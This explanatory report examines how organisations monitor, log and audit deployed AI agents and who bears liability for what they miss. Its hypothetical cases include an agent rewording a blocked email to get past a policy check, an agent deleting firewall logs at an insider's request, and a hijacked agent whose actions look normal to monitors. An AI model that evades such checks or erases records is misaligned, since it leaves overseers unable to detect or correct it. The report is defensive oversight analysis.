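# Monitoring deployed AI agents: what organisations can see, and who is liable for what they miss

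## What monitoring an AI agent involves, and the kinds of liability at stake

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools to pursue a goal over several steps, with effects outside the conversation. Organisations run agents to write code, process documents, answer customers and arrange bookings. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, either in its own operations or to serve its customers. The provider is the company that makes or sells the agent or its underlying model. One company can be both, as when an AI developer uses its own agent to work on its own software. An agent that can send messages, pay invoices or change records can also do these things wrongly, and a deployer that cannot see what its agents do may first learn of a mistake from the person it harmed.

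There is no settled definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as usually able to plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise definition, which requires a repeating loop in which the model plans, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, and the outcome returns to the model as new input. The loop matters for oversight because the instruction does not fix the steps. Identical prompts can lead to different actions, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries. A deployer therefore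 cannot work out what an agent did from its instructions alone.

### Why an agent needs different oversight from a chatbot

A chatbot's errors usually do harm only after a person relies on its text, and that person has a chance to notice them first. When an agent's model produces the words "send this message", other software sends it, so nobody has a chance to notice an error beforehand unless the deployer has built one in.

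How much damage an agent can cause depends on the range of actions its tools and permissions allow and on its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself what to do next. IMDA treats these two factors separately. An agent that follows a detailed procedure has little autonomy, but it can still cause a large loss if it has permission to issue payments.

Speed widens the difference between supervising agents and supervising people. Reid and colleagues point out that a failure can spread through a system of agents before a person can step in. A deployer may also run many copies of one agent, so a single flaw appears in all of them. Relying on a supervisor to spot an odd decision and ask about it suits work done at human pace.

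Agents also act through accounts and access rights that someone else gave them, and other systems treat those rights as proof that an action is legitimate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre illustrates the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. No alert sounds and the logs look normal, because a trusted account performed every action. Each step in the scenario is an ordinary security failure.

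### An email that should not have gone out

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that does not require an attacker. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed private information. The company has to find out what happened, whether the agent broke a rule, and who or what was responsible.

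Nian and colleagues argue in a position paper that, for most deployed agent systems, these questions cannot be answered with confidence. Their evidence comes from open-source projects rather than from the commercial systems where the questions matter most. The case is still useful because it shows what a company would have needed in place before the email was sent.

### Five things a deployer must be able to do

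The company would have needed to know which agents it runs, tell which agent took each action, record those actions, have a person or a program review them, and stop or reverse them. The order matters because a failure at an early step undermines most of the later ones. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) discuss much the same steps in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities. They drew on regulators' guidance and developers' own documents, so their report is good evidence of what informed bodies recommend but weak evidence of what deployers do.

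An agent inventory is a list of the agents an organisation runs, each with an owner, a purpose and its permissions. The list goes out of date quickly. As Reid and colleagues observe, software suppliers build agents into everyday office products, which puts them in the hands of non-technical staff by default. Some agents can also start further agents to handle parts of a task. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore advises organisations to compare the list periodically with the agents actually running, and to refuse access to any agent missing from it. An unknown agent is one that runs without the knowledge of those responsible for oversight. If an unknown agent sent the email, the company has no owner to question. Probably nobody set up its logging or reviewed its drafts, and nobody knows which process to shut down.

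Knowing that an agent exists does not help much if its actions look like somebody else's. An agent identity is a credential of the agent's own, which separates its actions from those of people and of other agents. Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which the link between an action and an accountable person breaks:

- several people or agents share one account;
- an agent serves many users, and the company does not record which of them it was serving on each task;
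- the company's identity system does not connect the agent to a responsible owner.

If the agent sends its email through the employee's mailbox with the employee's password, the log shows the correct account but wrongly identifies the employee as the sender. A reviewer sees ordinary staff correspondence. To stop the agent, the company has to lock the employee out as well.

Reid and colleagues argue that established standards can already close these gaps, so using a shared password is a choice, not a technical necessity. Short-lived agents are harder to handle. Bengio and colleagues note that some systems create and destroy agents too quickly for permanent credentials to be practical, so the deployer needs temporary ones instead.

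The third capacity is record-keeping. A log stores single events, such as a tool call with its time, arguments and result. A trace links the events of one run in order, from the instruction to the outcome. Thin logs are common and can mislead. If the log shows that the agent queried the customer database but omits the query and the data returned, the company can prove that the agent looked at customer records but can't tell whose. Nian and colleagues, who also propose measures of how complete a record is, describe a subtler case in which the agent first tries to send a different email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the message, and a person approves the second version. A record with only the database query and the final email would look the same whether the run was clean or the agent had found a way round the rule.

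More logging does not automatically solve this. Agents generate long, repetitive records in which important events are hard to find, and their tools may act outside the part of the system that the deployer watches, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns. The record also needs protection from the agent. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them. A tamper-evident record goes further by letting readers detect later changes.

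Recording everything an agent does creates a privacy risk. A full trace of the email incident would contain the private data that the email disclosed, so the company would hold a second sensitive copy. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) call this a paradox of traceability, because the logs that make an agent accountable can also become a form of surveillance. They suggest restricting access to incident records and setting retention rules that separate routine data from evidence a regulator may need, though these are research directions rather than finished solutions.

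A person or an automated system then has to review the record. In the arrangements IMDA describes, a person approves every action, approves only significant or critical steps, or observes and may audit the results afterwards. Requiring more approvals is not always safer, because people who face many requests come to trust the system's output and approve by reflex. Reid and colleagues warn that scrutiny can decline long before any visible failure. They propose testing reviewers by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch. In the running example, an employee who has approved a long series of harmless drafts may approve the harmful one without reading it, and the log will still show human approval.

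The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends automated detection of unusual behaviour alongside human review. Detectors compare actions with a normal pattern, so they may miss an agent that misuses a legitimate account for as long as its actions fit that pattern. According to Jenkins and colleagues, human oversight is effective when the responsible person has the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. For example, a reviewer lacks information if they can see the draft but not the database query behind it, and lacks the power to intervene if they can see both but cannot hold the message.

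Finally, the deployer must be able to stop an agent and undo what it did. Bengio and colleagues say operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through controls that the agent cannot tamper with. They hold whoever controls the environment where the agent runs responsible for reversing its effects, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. Stopping the main agent may not be enough, since agents it started can keep running unless they are shut down too. Some actions cannot be undone. For example, the company can ask the recipient of an email to delete it but cannot make them forget it. Irreversible actions therefore have to be checked beforehand, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that a human approve any high-impact or hard-to-undo step before an agent takes it.

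The five depend heavily, but not entirely, on one another. A mail filter that blocks account numbers would have caught the message whichever agent wrote it, even one the company didn't know about, and an administrator can close an account without understanding what was using it. Such measures limit the damage, but the company still can't say how many similar emails went out before. A monitoring gap is any agent, action or context that the deployer cannot see, reconstruct or act on in time.

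### Logging, monitoring and audit

The terms logging, monitoring and auditing are often used interchangeably, but a company can do one without the others. Logging means storing records of events. Monitoring means having people or software watch agents' actions as they run, to notice and stop trouble. Auditing means reconstructing past actions from records, checking them against rules and assigning responsibility.

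A company that keeps good logs but doesn't monitor its agent will hear about the email from the recipient, though it may then be able to explain it within hours. If it monitors well but keeps poor logs, it may catch the draft in time, but it will struggle to show later that its controls worked or that the emails it let through were harmless. Nian and colleagues likewise reject the view that blocking bad actions removes the need for audit. The company still needs to explain the actions it blocked and keep a record of those it allowed.

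The deployer shares control of this monitoring with others. Bengio and colleagues propose that the agent's developer build the logging, and that the deployer configure it, protect the logs and set up alerts. A company that buys an agent can switch on only the logging that the provider built. Third parties, such as the outside service that the agent queried before it wrote the email, may also hold some of the evidence. The deployer may therefore have to answer the recipient's complaint even when the monitoring gap began with the provider.

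### Four kinds of consequence

The first harm from the email is operational loss, which is damage to the company itself. Staff stop other work to investigate, the company suspends the agent, and some customers leave. With other agents, the loss might be a deleted database or a payment to the wrong supplier. The company suffers this loss even if nobody brings a claim. Poor records increase the loss, because a company that cannot tell which emails were affected has to treat all of them as suspect.

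Breach of contract depends on what the company promised. If it had agreed with a business customer to keep the customer's data confidential, the email may breach that agreement even though no employee wrote it. The contract may also require records or human review, in which case a monitoring gap could be a separate breach. The deployer's own contract with the provider may include a liability cap, which limits how much the deployer can recover from the provider and may leave the deployer with most of the loss.

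A company can face civil liability to people harmed by its agent even if they have no contract with the company, such as the person whose details went to a stranger. They might argue that the company supervised the agent carelessly. They might also rely on vicarious liability, which makes one party legally responsible for a wrong committed by someone acting on its behalf, even if that party was not at fault. That doctrine developed around human workers, and whether it extends to software is open to argument. The provider can also face claims. As Jenkins and colleagues explain, the revised EU Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI systems, can count as a product for the purposes of liability without fault.

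Public authorities impose regulatory penalties to enforce statutes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that control personal data to comply with its principles and to be able to demonstrate that they do. The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including record-keeping and human oversight, and divides them among providers, deployers and others. Jenkins and colleagues argue that the difficulty with agents is less that rules are lacking than that these legal roles fit poorly with a workflow that several companies run together.

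The role of harm differs between these kinds of liability. Suppose the recipient deletes the email at once and tells nobody else, and the customer suffers no harm. A claim for damages would probably fail, because a claimant normally has to prove that the defendant's conduct caused harm. A breach of contract can exist without loss, but it seldom leads to substantial damages. A regulator can still ask what controls the company had over the agent, and can find a breach if the company cannot demonstrate them. Conversely, an agent that sends a customer a wrong delivery date may cause a loss and give the customer a valid claim without breaking any rule about data or AI.

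## Engineering studies: what a record must contain to answer questions later

When the recipient of the misdirected email complains, the company can investigate using only what its systems stored while the agent was running. The proposal to give agents identifiers, monitor them in real time and log their activity comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Its aim was to let deployers, regulators and others know who uses agents, where, why and how.

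An identifier is a mark on an agent's output, such as a header on a request to another company's software. Its designer has to choose which outputs carry it, who can read it, and whether it names a specific agent or only shows that an agent was involved. Chan and colleagues would attach an "agent card" with details such as the agent's tools and permissions and the people answerable for it.

Real-time monitoring needs no stored log, but the monitoring program must decide immediately, so it works best with clear rules such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools. The deployer and the companies whose tools the agent calls can each keep an activity log for later investigation. The deployer's log better shows how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the tool company's log better shows how the agent's requests affected the tool. Chan and colleagues described options and trade-offs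 but tested none of them and left open how complete a log must be.

### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues work out what a record must contain by starting from the verdict an auditor has to deliver. In the email case, the verdict would state what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with a given rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. The record must meet one condition for each of these five parts.

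| Condition | Auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary details that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases that appear in the record; amount of activity in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Share of rules that the record can decide; time from a violation until the record reveals it |
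| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the original instruction; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can an auditor trust the record? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the record |

In the version of the email run where a policy check blocked the first draft and an employee approved a reworded one, suppose that five actions matter under the company's rules: the query to the customer records, the query to the outside service, the blocked attempt, the approval and the final sending. The log contains only the two queries and the final sending, so it covers three of the five actions, or 60%. Suppose also that an auditor needs four details to reconstruct each action (the tool, the time, the arguments and the result) and that the log keeps only the tool and the time. The log then has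 half the necessary detail for the actions it covers. A log that named every action but omitted nearly all the details would score 100% on coverage and close to zero on detail.

A phase is a stretch of steps of the same kind, such as a retry, an approval or a handoff to another agent. The email run has four phases: the queries, the blocked attempt, the approval and the sending. The log contains two of these phases and lacks two steps. Nian and colleagues measure the amount of missing activity separately because a record that covers nine phases out of ten may lack a single step or a thousand. They acknowledge that the coverage score is ambiguous, since an absent approval phase can mean either that nobody approved the email or that the system did not record the approval. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve the ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues treat this as an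 open problem.

Responsibility usually runs along a chain, from the component that carried out the action back to the person who gave the instruction. If the email agent had handed the drafting to a second agent, which used another company's add-on to fetch the customer's details, a log might record only the second agent. The measure counts how many links an auditor can trace back from the component that acted before reaching a gap. A gap near that component therefore excludes every link beyond it, including the one to the employee whose request started the run.

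Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when it meets thresholds that the deployer sets for its own circumstances, so its record does not have to be perfect on every measure. They give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. A company could adopt the framework, choose low thresholds and truthfully describe its agents as auditable.

### How one missing field can defeat a rule

The paper's most practical result concerns structural rules, which a program can check from recorded facts. The check can return three answers: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if any of the fields needed to decide it is missing from every recorded step that could supply those fields. The proof is short, because a decision requires all of the fields and the combined record lacks one.

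Suppose the company requires a person to approve any email containing customer data before the agent sends it. To check compliance, an auditor needs to know which tool the agent used, what the email contained, when it was sent, and who approved it and when. The log holds all of this except the approval. If an employee approves an email at 10:02 and the agent sends it at 10:03, the log is the same as if nobody had approved it, so the auditor cannot tell whether the rule was followed.

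The same is true of every other email under the rule, and more log entries of this form would not help. The record also can't show whether the company followed any other rule about approvals, such as one requiring the approver to be a manager. It can still show whether emails went only to addresses in the customer file, since checking that rule requires only the recipient's address. If the company has four rules and two concern approvals, the record can be used to check only the other two.

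Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from the definition of a necessary field. In practice an auditor may be able to settle the matter in other ways. An email without customer data complies whether or not anyone approved it. The approval may also survive in a chat message or a ticketing system, and the company can add it to the record if it can match it to the right email. But nobody can recover a field that left no trace. A deployer therefore has to choose which fields to record before the agent runs, based on the rules it expects to have to prove it followed. If the record includes an approval field, the system should write "none" when nobody approved, because an empty field leaves the auditor with the same doubt as a missing one.

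Many important rules, such as "Do not disclose information that could identify a customer", are not structural because they require judgement about the text. Nian and colleagues leave such rules to future research. The recipient of the email would say the company broke a similar rule. The company can prove mechanically that someone approved the message or that the agent had read a confidential table beforehand, but a person still has to judge whether the message disclosed too much.

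### Protecting the record from later changes

All of this assumes that the record is the one the system originally wrote. Nian and colleagues grade its protection on four levels:

- **Level 0:** nothing reveals a change, as in an ordinary database table that an administrator can edit.
- **Level 1:** the log accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones.
- **Level 2:** each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content of the entry before it. A change to an old entry alters its fingerprint and breaks the link to the next.
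- **Level 3:** the system also signs entries or batches of entries with a secret key, and an outsider can verify the signature without relying on the company that ran the agent.

Levels 2 and 3 produce tamper-evident records. The techniques predate AI agents, and Nian and colleagues build on cryptographic work from 2009. However, only two of the earlier approaches to agent oversight they surveyed offer any such protection. Chaining works better when another party holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, because whoever runs the log then cannot rebuild the whole chain without being detected.

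If the company signs its log the day after the complaint, the signature shows that nobody has changed the log since then, but not whether someone changed it the night before. A signature also does not make an entry true or complete. If the log has no approval field, signing it does not show whether anyone approved the email.

### What the experiments found

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results. The most quoted figure comes from scanning six open-source agent projects with Agent Audit, a program that checks code for security weaknesses without running it. Agent Audit reported 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without validating it.

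The scan of the six projects found security weaknesses, not missing log entries. Nian and colleagues reason that a project with basic security gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. The count may also include many false positives. The scan placed 134 of its 617 findings in its highest confidence tier. When they scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the same program, it produced 680 raw findings and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because the assistant gives its extensions broad access by design. Several of the six projects are research code, so the count is weak evidence of how companies configure the agents they buy.

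The evidence on delay is more direct. Aegis, a program that sits between an agent's model and its tools, checks each proposed action against the deployer's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It writes a signed and chained record of each decision, at level 3. Across 1,000 consecutive actions, the check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of checks took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. This delay is negligible compared with the one to thirty seconds a model typically takes to respond, but it excludes the time a held action waits for review.

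Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless actions (1.2%). A prepared set cannot show how Aegis would perform against new attacks, and six errors are too few to estimate that error rate precisely. Aegis records the component that acted but not everyone upstream of it, so the chain of responsibility remains incomplete. The experiment does show that a deployer can check actions before they run and keep a tamper-evident record without noticeably slowing an agent.

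The remaining experiments test what a company can recover when the logs are gone. As each agent writes, the method being tested slightly adjusts the model's choice of words according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor with access to the key register can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens (the word fragments a model produces) to the right agent. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the alternatives.

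That may give an investigator a lead, but it is a weak basis for blame. The deployer also has to build in the pattern before anything goes wrong. In the email case, the method might suggest which agent wrote the offending paragraph, but it could not show what the database returned, whether anyone approved the message or whether the agent followed the rules.

All three sets of results rely on tools that Nian and colleagues built themselves, and they call for independent replication. They have not yet run a full audit of a deployed system, from a known violation to a verdict. Their evidence shows that the parts are feasible, but nobody has shown that a company can assemble them into a record that would hold up in a dispute.

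### What the current standards cover

A deployer needs agreed field names to combine its agents' logs from different products. The main candidate for calls to models and tools is *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the data that software produces about its own operation. A span is the record of one operation, and linked spans form a trace.

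For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's conventions require recording the type of operation and recommend recording the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The deployer has to opt in to record the arguments and the result. The conventions also advise against capturing model instructions, user messages and outputs by default, because these are often large and sensitive, and storing them can be costly or raise regulatory problems. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, they recommend storing this content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the trace.

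A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds fields for the agent's identifier, name and version and for the conversation it belongs to. Neither document lists a field for human approval. With the default settings, the company's trace might show that version 1.2 of a certain agent called the email tool at 10:03, but not the recipient, the text or the approver. Such a trace has the high coverage and low detail described above, and nobody could tell from it whether the approval rule was followed unless the deployer had added a field of its own. The defaults are sensible for finding software faults, because engineers mostly need to know which step failed and how long it took, but an audit needs the content that the defaults leave out.

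The conventions are also unfinished, and most of the fields for AI are still marked "Development". The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August, according to Wang (2026), *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on a software vendor's blog. OpenTelemetry's notice, *Moved*, confirms the new location. Field names may therefore still change, so a company that keeps logs for years should store the format version with them.

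Standards for agent identity are at a similar stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, list the candidates, each of which does part of the job:

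- OAuth issues tokens that give software limited access to a service, and OpenID Connect builds on it to confirm identities.
- SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities of their own.
- SCIM creates, updates and withdraws accounts across several systems.
- The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data, relies on OAuth to authorise access.

The company could use these standards today to give its email agent a separate account and a token that allows it to send mail but not delete it. The standards do not yet settle how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, or how to tie an agent's action back to the person who authorised it. Booth and colleagues ask the public about both. The initial project would leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

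The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on NIST's next steps. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST blog series, continued the work in October. Even a finished identity standard would cover only part of an audit, because a token shows what an agent had permission to do, and the company still needs a log to show what the agent did.

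### Records across several agents and organisations

The email agent called an outside service, so another company holds part of the evidence. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent and can impose one log format. In the second, several organisations work in a shared environment under agreed rules, but none can inspect or change the others' agents at will. In the third, which is the most open, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. A company's records of its own agents may be good but stop where a partner's agent took over.

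Ordinary office work breaks up the evidence further. Staff copy an agent's output into reports and emails without the details of how the agent produced it. Chan and colleagues point out that one agent may also continue another's task, so investigators may have to join the logs of both. Nian and colleagues list an open problem in how several parties, each with a partial trace, could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the whole record.

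*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a record-keeping system designed mainly for groups of robots and software agents in factories and warehouses. Each agent signs every message it sends and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. At fixed intervals, the system computes one fingerprint for all the messages in that period and links it to the previous fingerprint. The manufacturer, the operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same fingerprint, so any of them can verify the record and none can rewrite it.

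A second layer estimates responsibility. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, then looks for the smallest set of remaining messages that, if changed, would have prevented the harm. If two agents each gave an order sufficient to cause the harm, each receives a score of one half, whereas a method that looks for a single culprit would have to pick one of them. The system then reruns the events without the suspected cause to confirm the result. If evidence is missing, the system widens the range of possible scores rather than clearing anyone.

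Better methods are needed. Du and Chen cite an earlier benchmark on which the best methods of this type identified the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in only 14.2%. In their own tests on groups of agents solving school mathematics problems, Audita cut the error in assigning responsibility to about a third.

Audita's guarantees depend on assumptions that a typical deployer will struggle to meet. The system must be able to rerun events exactly, every influence between agents must pass through the recorded channel, and nobody may steal a signing key. A company that rents a model from a provider usually cannot rerun it exactly, so Du and Chen offer statistical confirmation instead. The channel assumption is harder to satisfy, because agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. If one agent edits a customer's record and the email agent reads it an hour later,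 the influence passes through the database and does not appear in any message between them. Audita is therefore more promising for a closed system, where one operator controls the channels, than for a loose collection of office agents.

### Recording is not reviewing

*AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026), a conceptual paper without measurements, notes that tools that collect logs and traces from agents do not change what an agent does while it runs. Somebody has to review the logs and traces, and the number of actions makes that difficult.

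Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 10 of those actions are failures. One reviewer checks 420 randomly chosen actions a day, one a minute for seven hours, and recognises every failure they see. On average, the reviewer finds one failure about every 24 days, while nearly 240 occur in that time. The company would need about 119 such reviewers to see half of the failures.

Random checks are a poor way to find rare failures, but they are still worth doing because they show how common a problem is. If 1% of actions failed, the same reviewer would see about four failures a day and would soon know that something was wrong.

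Suppose the company adds an automated monitor that detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. It catches 9 of the 10 failures but also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless actions, so fewer than 1% of the roughly 1,009 alerts are real. A reviewer who gets through 420 alerts a day will see between three and four failures, far more than with random checks. But the reviewer will also dismiss more than a hundred false alerts for each real one, which encourages the same reflexive response as a long queue of approval requests.

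The false alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. A monitor that caught every failure would add one real alert a day. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 900 alerts a day, and one reviewer could then check the rest in under two hours. At its measured error rate of 1.2%, Aegis would stop or hold about 1,200 harmless actions a day, each of which might delay a customer or an employee.

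The usual reply is to review actions according to their risk. Chan and colleagues argue that riskier activities should be monitored in more detail, and suggest pausing an agent's most consequential actions until the user confirms them, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. Suppose that 2,000 of the company's daily actions are payments, deletions or messages to outsiders, and that these include 8 of the 10 failures. With the same reviewer and monitor, the results are then as follows.

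| What the reviewer checks | Number available | Failures seen per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all actions | 100,000 | 0.04 |
| Random sample of high-risk actions | 2,000 | 1.7 |
| Alerts on all actions | 1,009 | 3.7 |
| Alerts on high-risk actions | 27 | 7.2 |

With only 27 alerts to check, the reviewer can read each one carefully and spend the rest of the day sampling other actions. Some of those should come from the 98,000 actions the company considers low-risk, because that group contains the other two failures and the company may have misjudged which actions are risky.

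Risk-based review also depends on what the record contains. To pick out large payments or messages to outsiders, a monitor needs the amount or the recipient. Both are tool arguments, which the OpenTelemetry defaults omit. A monitor can read these details as the action passes, but unless they are stored, a reviewer who looks at the alert an hour later cannot see them.

Reviewing actions one at a time also misses some harms. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job applicants, where bias may become visible only across many decisions. Each rejection could look reasonable to a reviewer. To find such a pattern, the company has to keep comparable records for months and analyse them together.

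### The cost of keeping everything

Keeping records for a long time makes storage an expense. If each of the 100,000 daily actions carried 50 kilobytes of instructions, inputs and outputs (again an illustrative figure), the company would collect about 5 gigabytes a day, or 1.8 terabytes a year. The disks are affordable, but indexing, searching and securing the records would cost more, as would the expertise to analyse them.

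Privacy is the harder limit, because every full log is another copy of sensitive data. Chan and colleagues report that some model providers offer business customers a service that stores no inputs or outputs. A deployer that chooses this service creates fewer copies of sensitive data but can't get evidence from the provider after an incident. For the deployer's own logs, Chan and colleagues suggest giving most readers summaries or records without names, and releasing identifiable records only to someone who shows a compelling need.

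Nian and colleagues add selective recording, redaction, encryption and storing fingerprints instead of content, but they have not established which of these leave a record good enough for an audit. Redaction can easily remove a field needed to check a rule. If the company deletes recipients' addresses from its log, it can no longer show that emails went only to approved addresses. It could store the result of the check instead ("recipient on approved list: yes"), but an auditor would then have to trust the program that did the check.

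Removing an old entry from a chained log breaks the chain, so a company that may have to erase personal data should keep the content elsewhere and put only its fingerprint in the log. After deleting the text of the email, the company could still prove that the agent sent a message at 10:03 and that nobody has altered the entry since, but it could no longer show what the message said.

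## Surveys: planned use of agents against readiness to monitor them

Surveys supply most of the evidence on whether companies keep such records, or even know which agents they run. In August and September 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior managers in 24 countries, half in IT and half in other parts of the business. In the resulting report, *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 23% of companies used agents at least moderately, 74% expected to do so within two years, and 21% reported a mature model for governing them. Deloitte included only organisations that already had at least one AI system in daily use, so a sample of all companies would almost certainly show less use of agents.

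The 21% is a self-rating of governance and does not measure monitoring. Deloitte does not define "mature", and governance can mean a written policy, a committee that approves projects, or a list of decisions reserved for people. A company could have all of these and log little of what its agents do, or record every tool call and still answer no because its policy was a draft. Deloitte recommends real-time monitoring and audit trails for agents but does not report how many companies have either. It also interviewed 15 executives, one of whom had discovered that nobody kept a clear list of the AI tools and models in use.

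Deloitte compares a forecast, the 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately, with the 21% that had mature governance in 2025. Use in 2025 was almost level with governance, at 23%. Deloitte does not report how many companies had both, so the share using agents at least moderately without mature governance could be anywhere from 2%, if every company with mature governance was also at least a moderate user, to 23%, if none was.

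If 74% of companies use agents at least moderately by late 2027, as forecast, and the share with mature governance stays at 21%, at least 53% will be using agents without mature governance. Governance will probably improve. The share of companies that called themselves highly prepared on AI risk and governance in general rose by six points in a year, to 30%. If the share with mature governance grew at that pace, it would reach 33% after two years, and at least 41% of companies would still be using agents without it.

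Deloitte's 74% is best read as a statement of intent, because companies' plans tend to run ahead of events. A quarter of Deloitte's respondents had moved 40% or more of their AI experiments into production, and 54% expected to get there within three to six months, yet Deloitte warns that projects planned for three months can take eighteen. US data allow a partial check on such plans. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 18% of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and firms' answers implied a rise to 22% within six months. In a later summary, the same researchers report that use was about 18% in April and that firms again expected about 22% by the autumn. The six months were not quite over by then, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026)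 describes some growth since December, within a range of 17% to 20%.

### How many firms use agents at all

Official statisticians try to represent all firms, and they find far fewer agents. For its *AI Adoption Research*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 private businesses of five or more employees between February and May 2025. It found that 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used "agentic AI", or about 1% of all businesses. Of the businesses that used AI or planned to, another 13% intended to adopt agents, or fewer than 3% of all businesses. If all those plans succeeded, about 4% of businesses would have agents.

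The 1% figure is rough because it rests on 59 businesses, and the survey's design misses some agents. Interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology, so the results leave out AI that staff use without that person's knowledge. In 100 longer interviews, few participants knew the term "agentic AI", and businesses that used AI were often unclear about what kind it was. A manager whose office software had recently added an agent could sincerely have said the business used none. Of the 59 businesses, 65% had bought a ready-made product and 12% had developed or adapted their own. Most therefore depend on a supplier for whatever logging they have.

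Fieldwork ended in May 2025, a long time ago for this technology. More recent official figures come from the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) and the UK's national statistics office, ONS. Soon's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* (2026) reports a survey by Singapore's Ministry of Manpower, and Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) covers spring 2026. The last column of the table gives the figure from each source that comes closest to a count of agents.

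| Source | Sample and dates | Use any AI | Closest figure for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | 3,500 UK businesses with 5 or more employees, February–May 2025 | 16% | 7% of AI users have "agentic AI" (about 1% of all businesses) |
| UK government | 4,450 UK businesses, including sole traders, October 2025–January 2026 | 41% of those that handle digital data | 5% of AI users have automated decision-making (about 2% of all businesses) |
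| Soon | 2,560 private establishments in Singapore, January–March 2026 | 28.5%, including firms still planning | 3.8% of firms have integrated AI into core processes |
| Statistics Canada | 9,251 Canadian businesses, April–May 2026 | 19.2% | 28.2% of AI users have "virtual agents or chat bots" (about 5% of all businesses) |
| ONS | UK businesses with 10 or more employees, June 2026 | 35% | No category for agents |

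None of the later surveys counts agents in the sense used here. The UK government defines automated decision-making as the use of tools that decide without human involvement. That would include a credit-scoring program that takes no further action and exclude an email agent whose drafts an employee approves. The Canadian category includes both an agent that issues refunds and a chatbot that only gives opening hours. A firm in the Singapore survey can integrate AI into its processes without giving it any freedom to act.

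In Canada, the share of AI-using businesses with AI decision-making systems rose from 5.7% to 13.7% in a year, while the share of all businesses using AI rose from 12.2% to 19.2%. Multiplying these shares shows that the proportion of all businesses with such systems rose almost fourfold, from about 0.7% to 2.6%. The share of UK firms with agents today is therefore probably well above DSIT's 1%.

Better figures may come from regulators and statistics offices that ask specifically about agents. According to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority did so in a voluntary survey of UK financial firms, open until 31 July. Statistics Canada plans new statistics on businesses' use of AI technologies from 2027.

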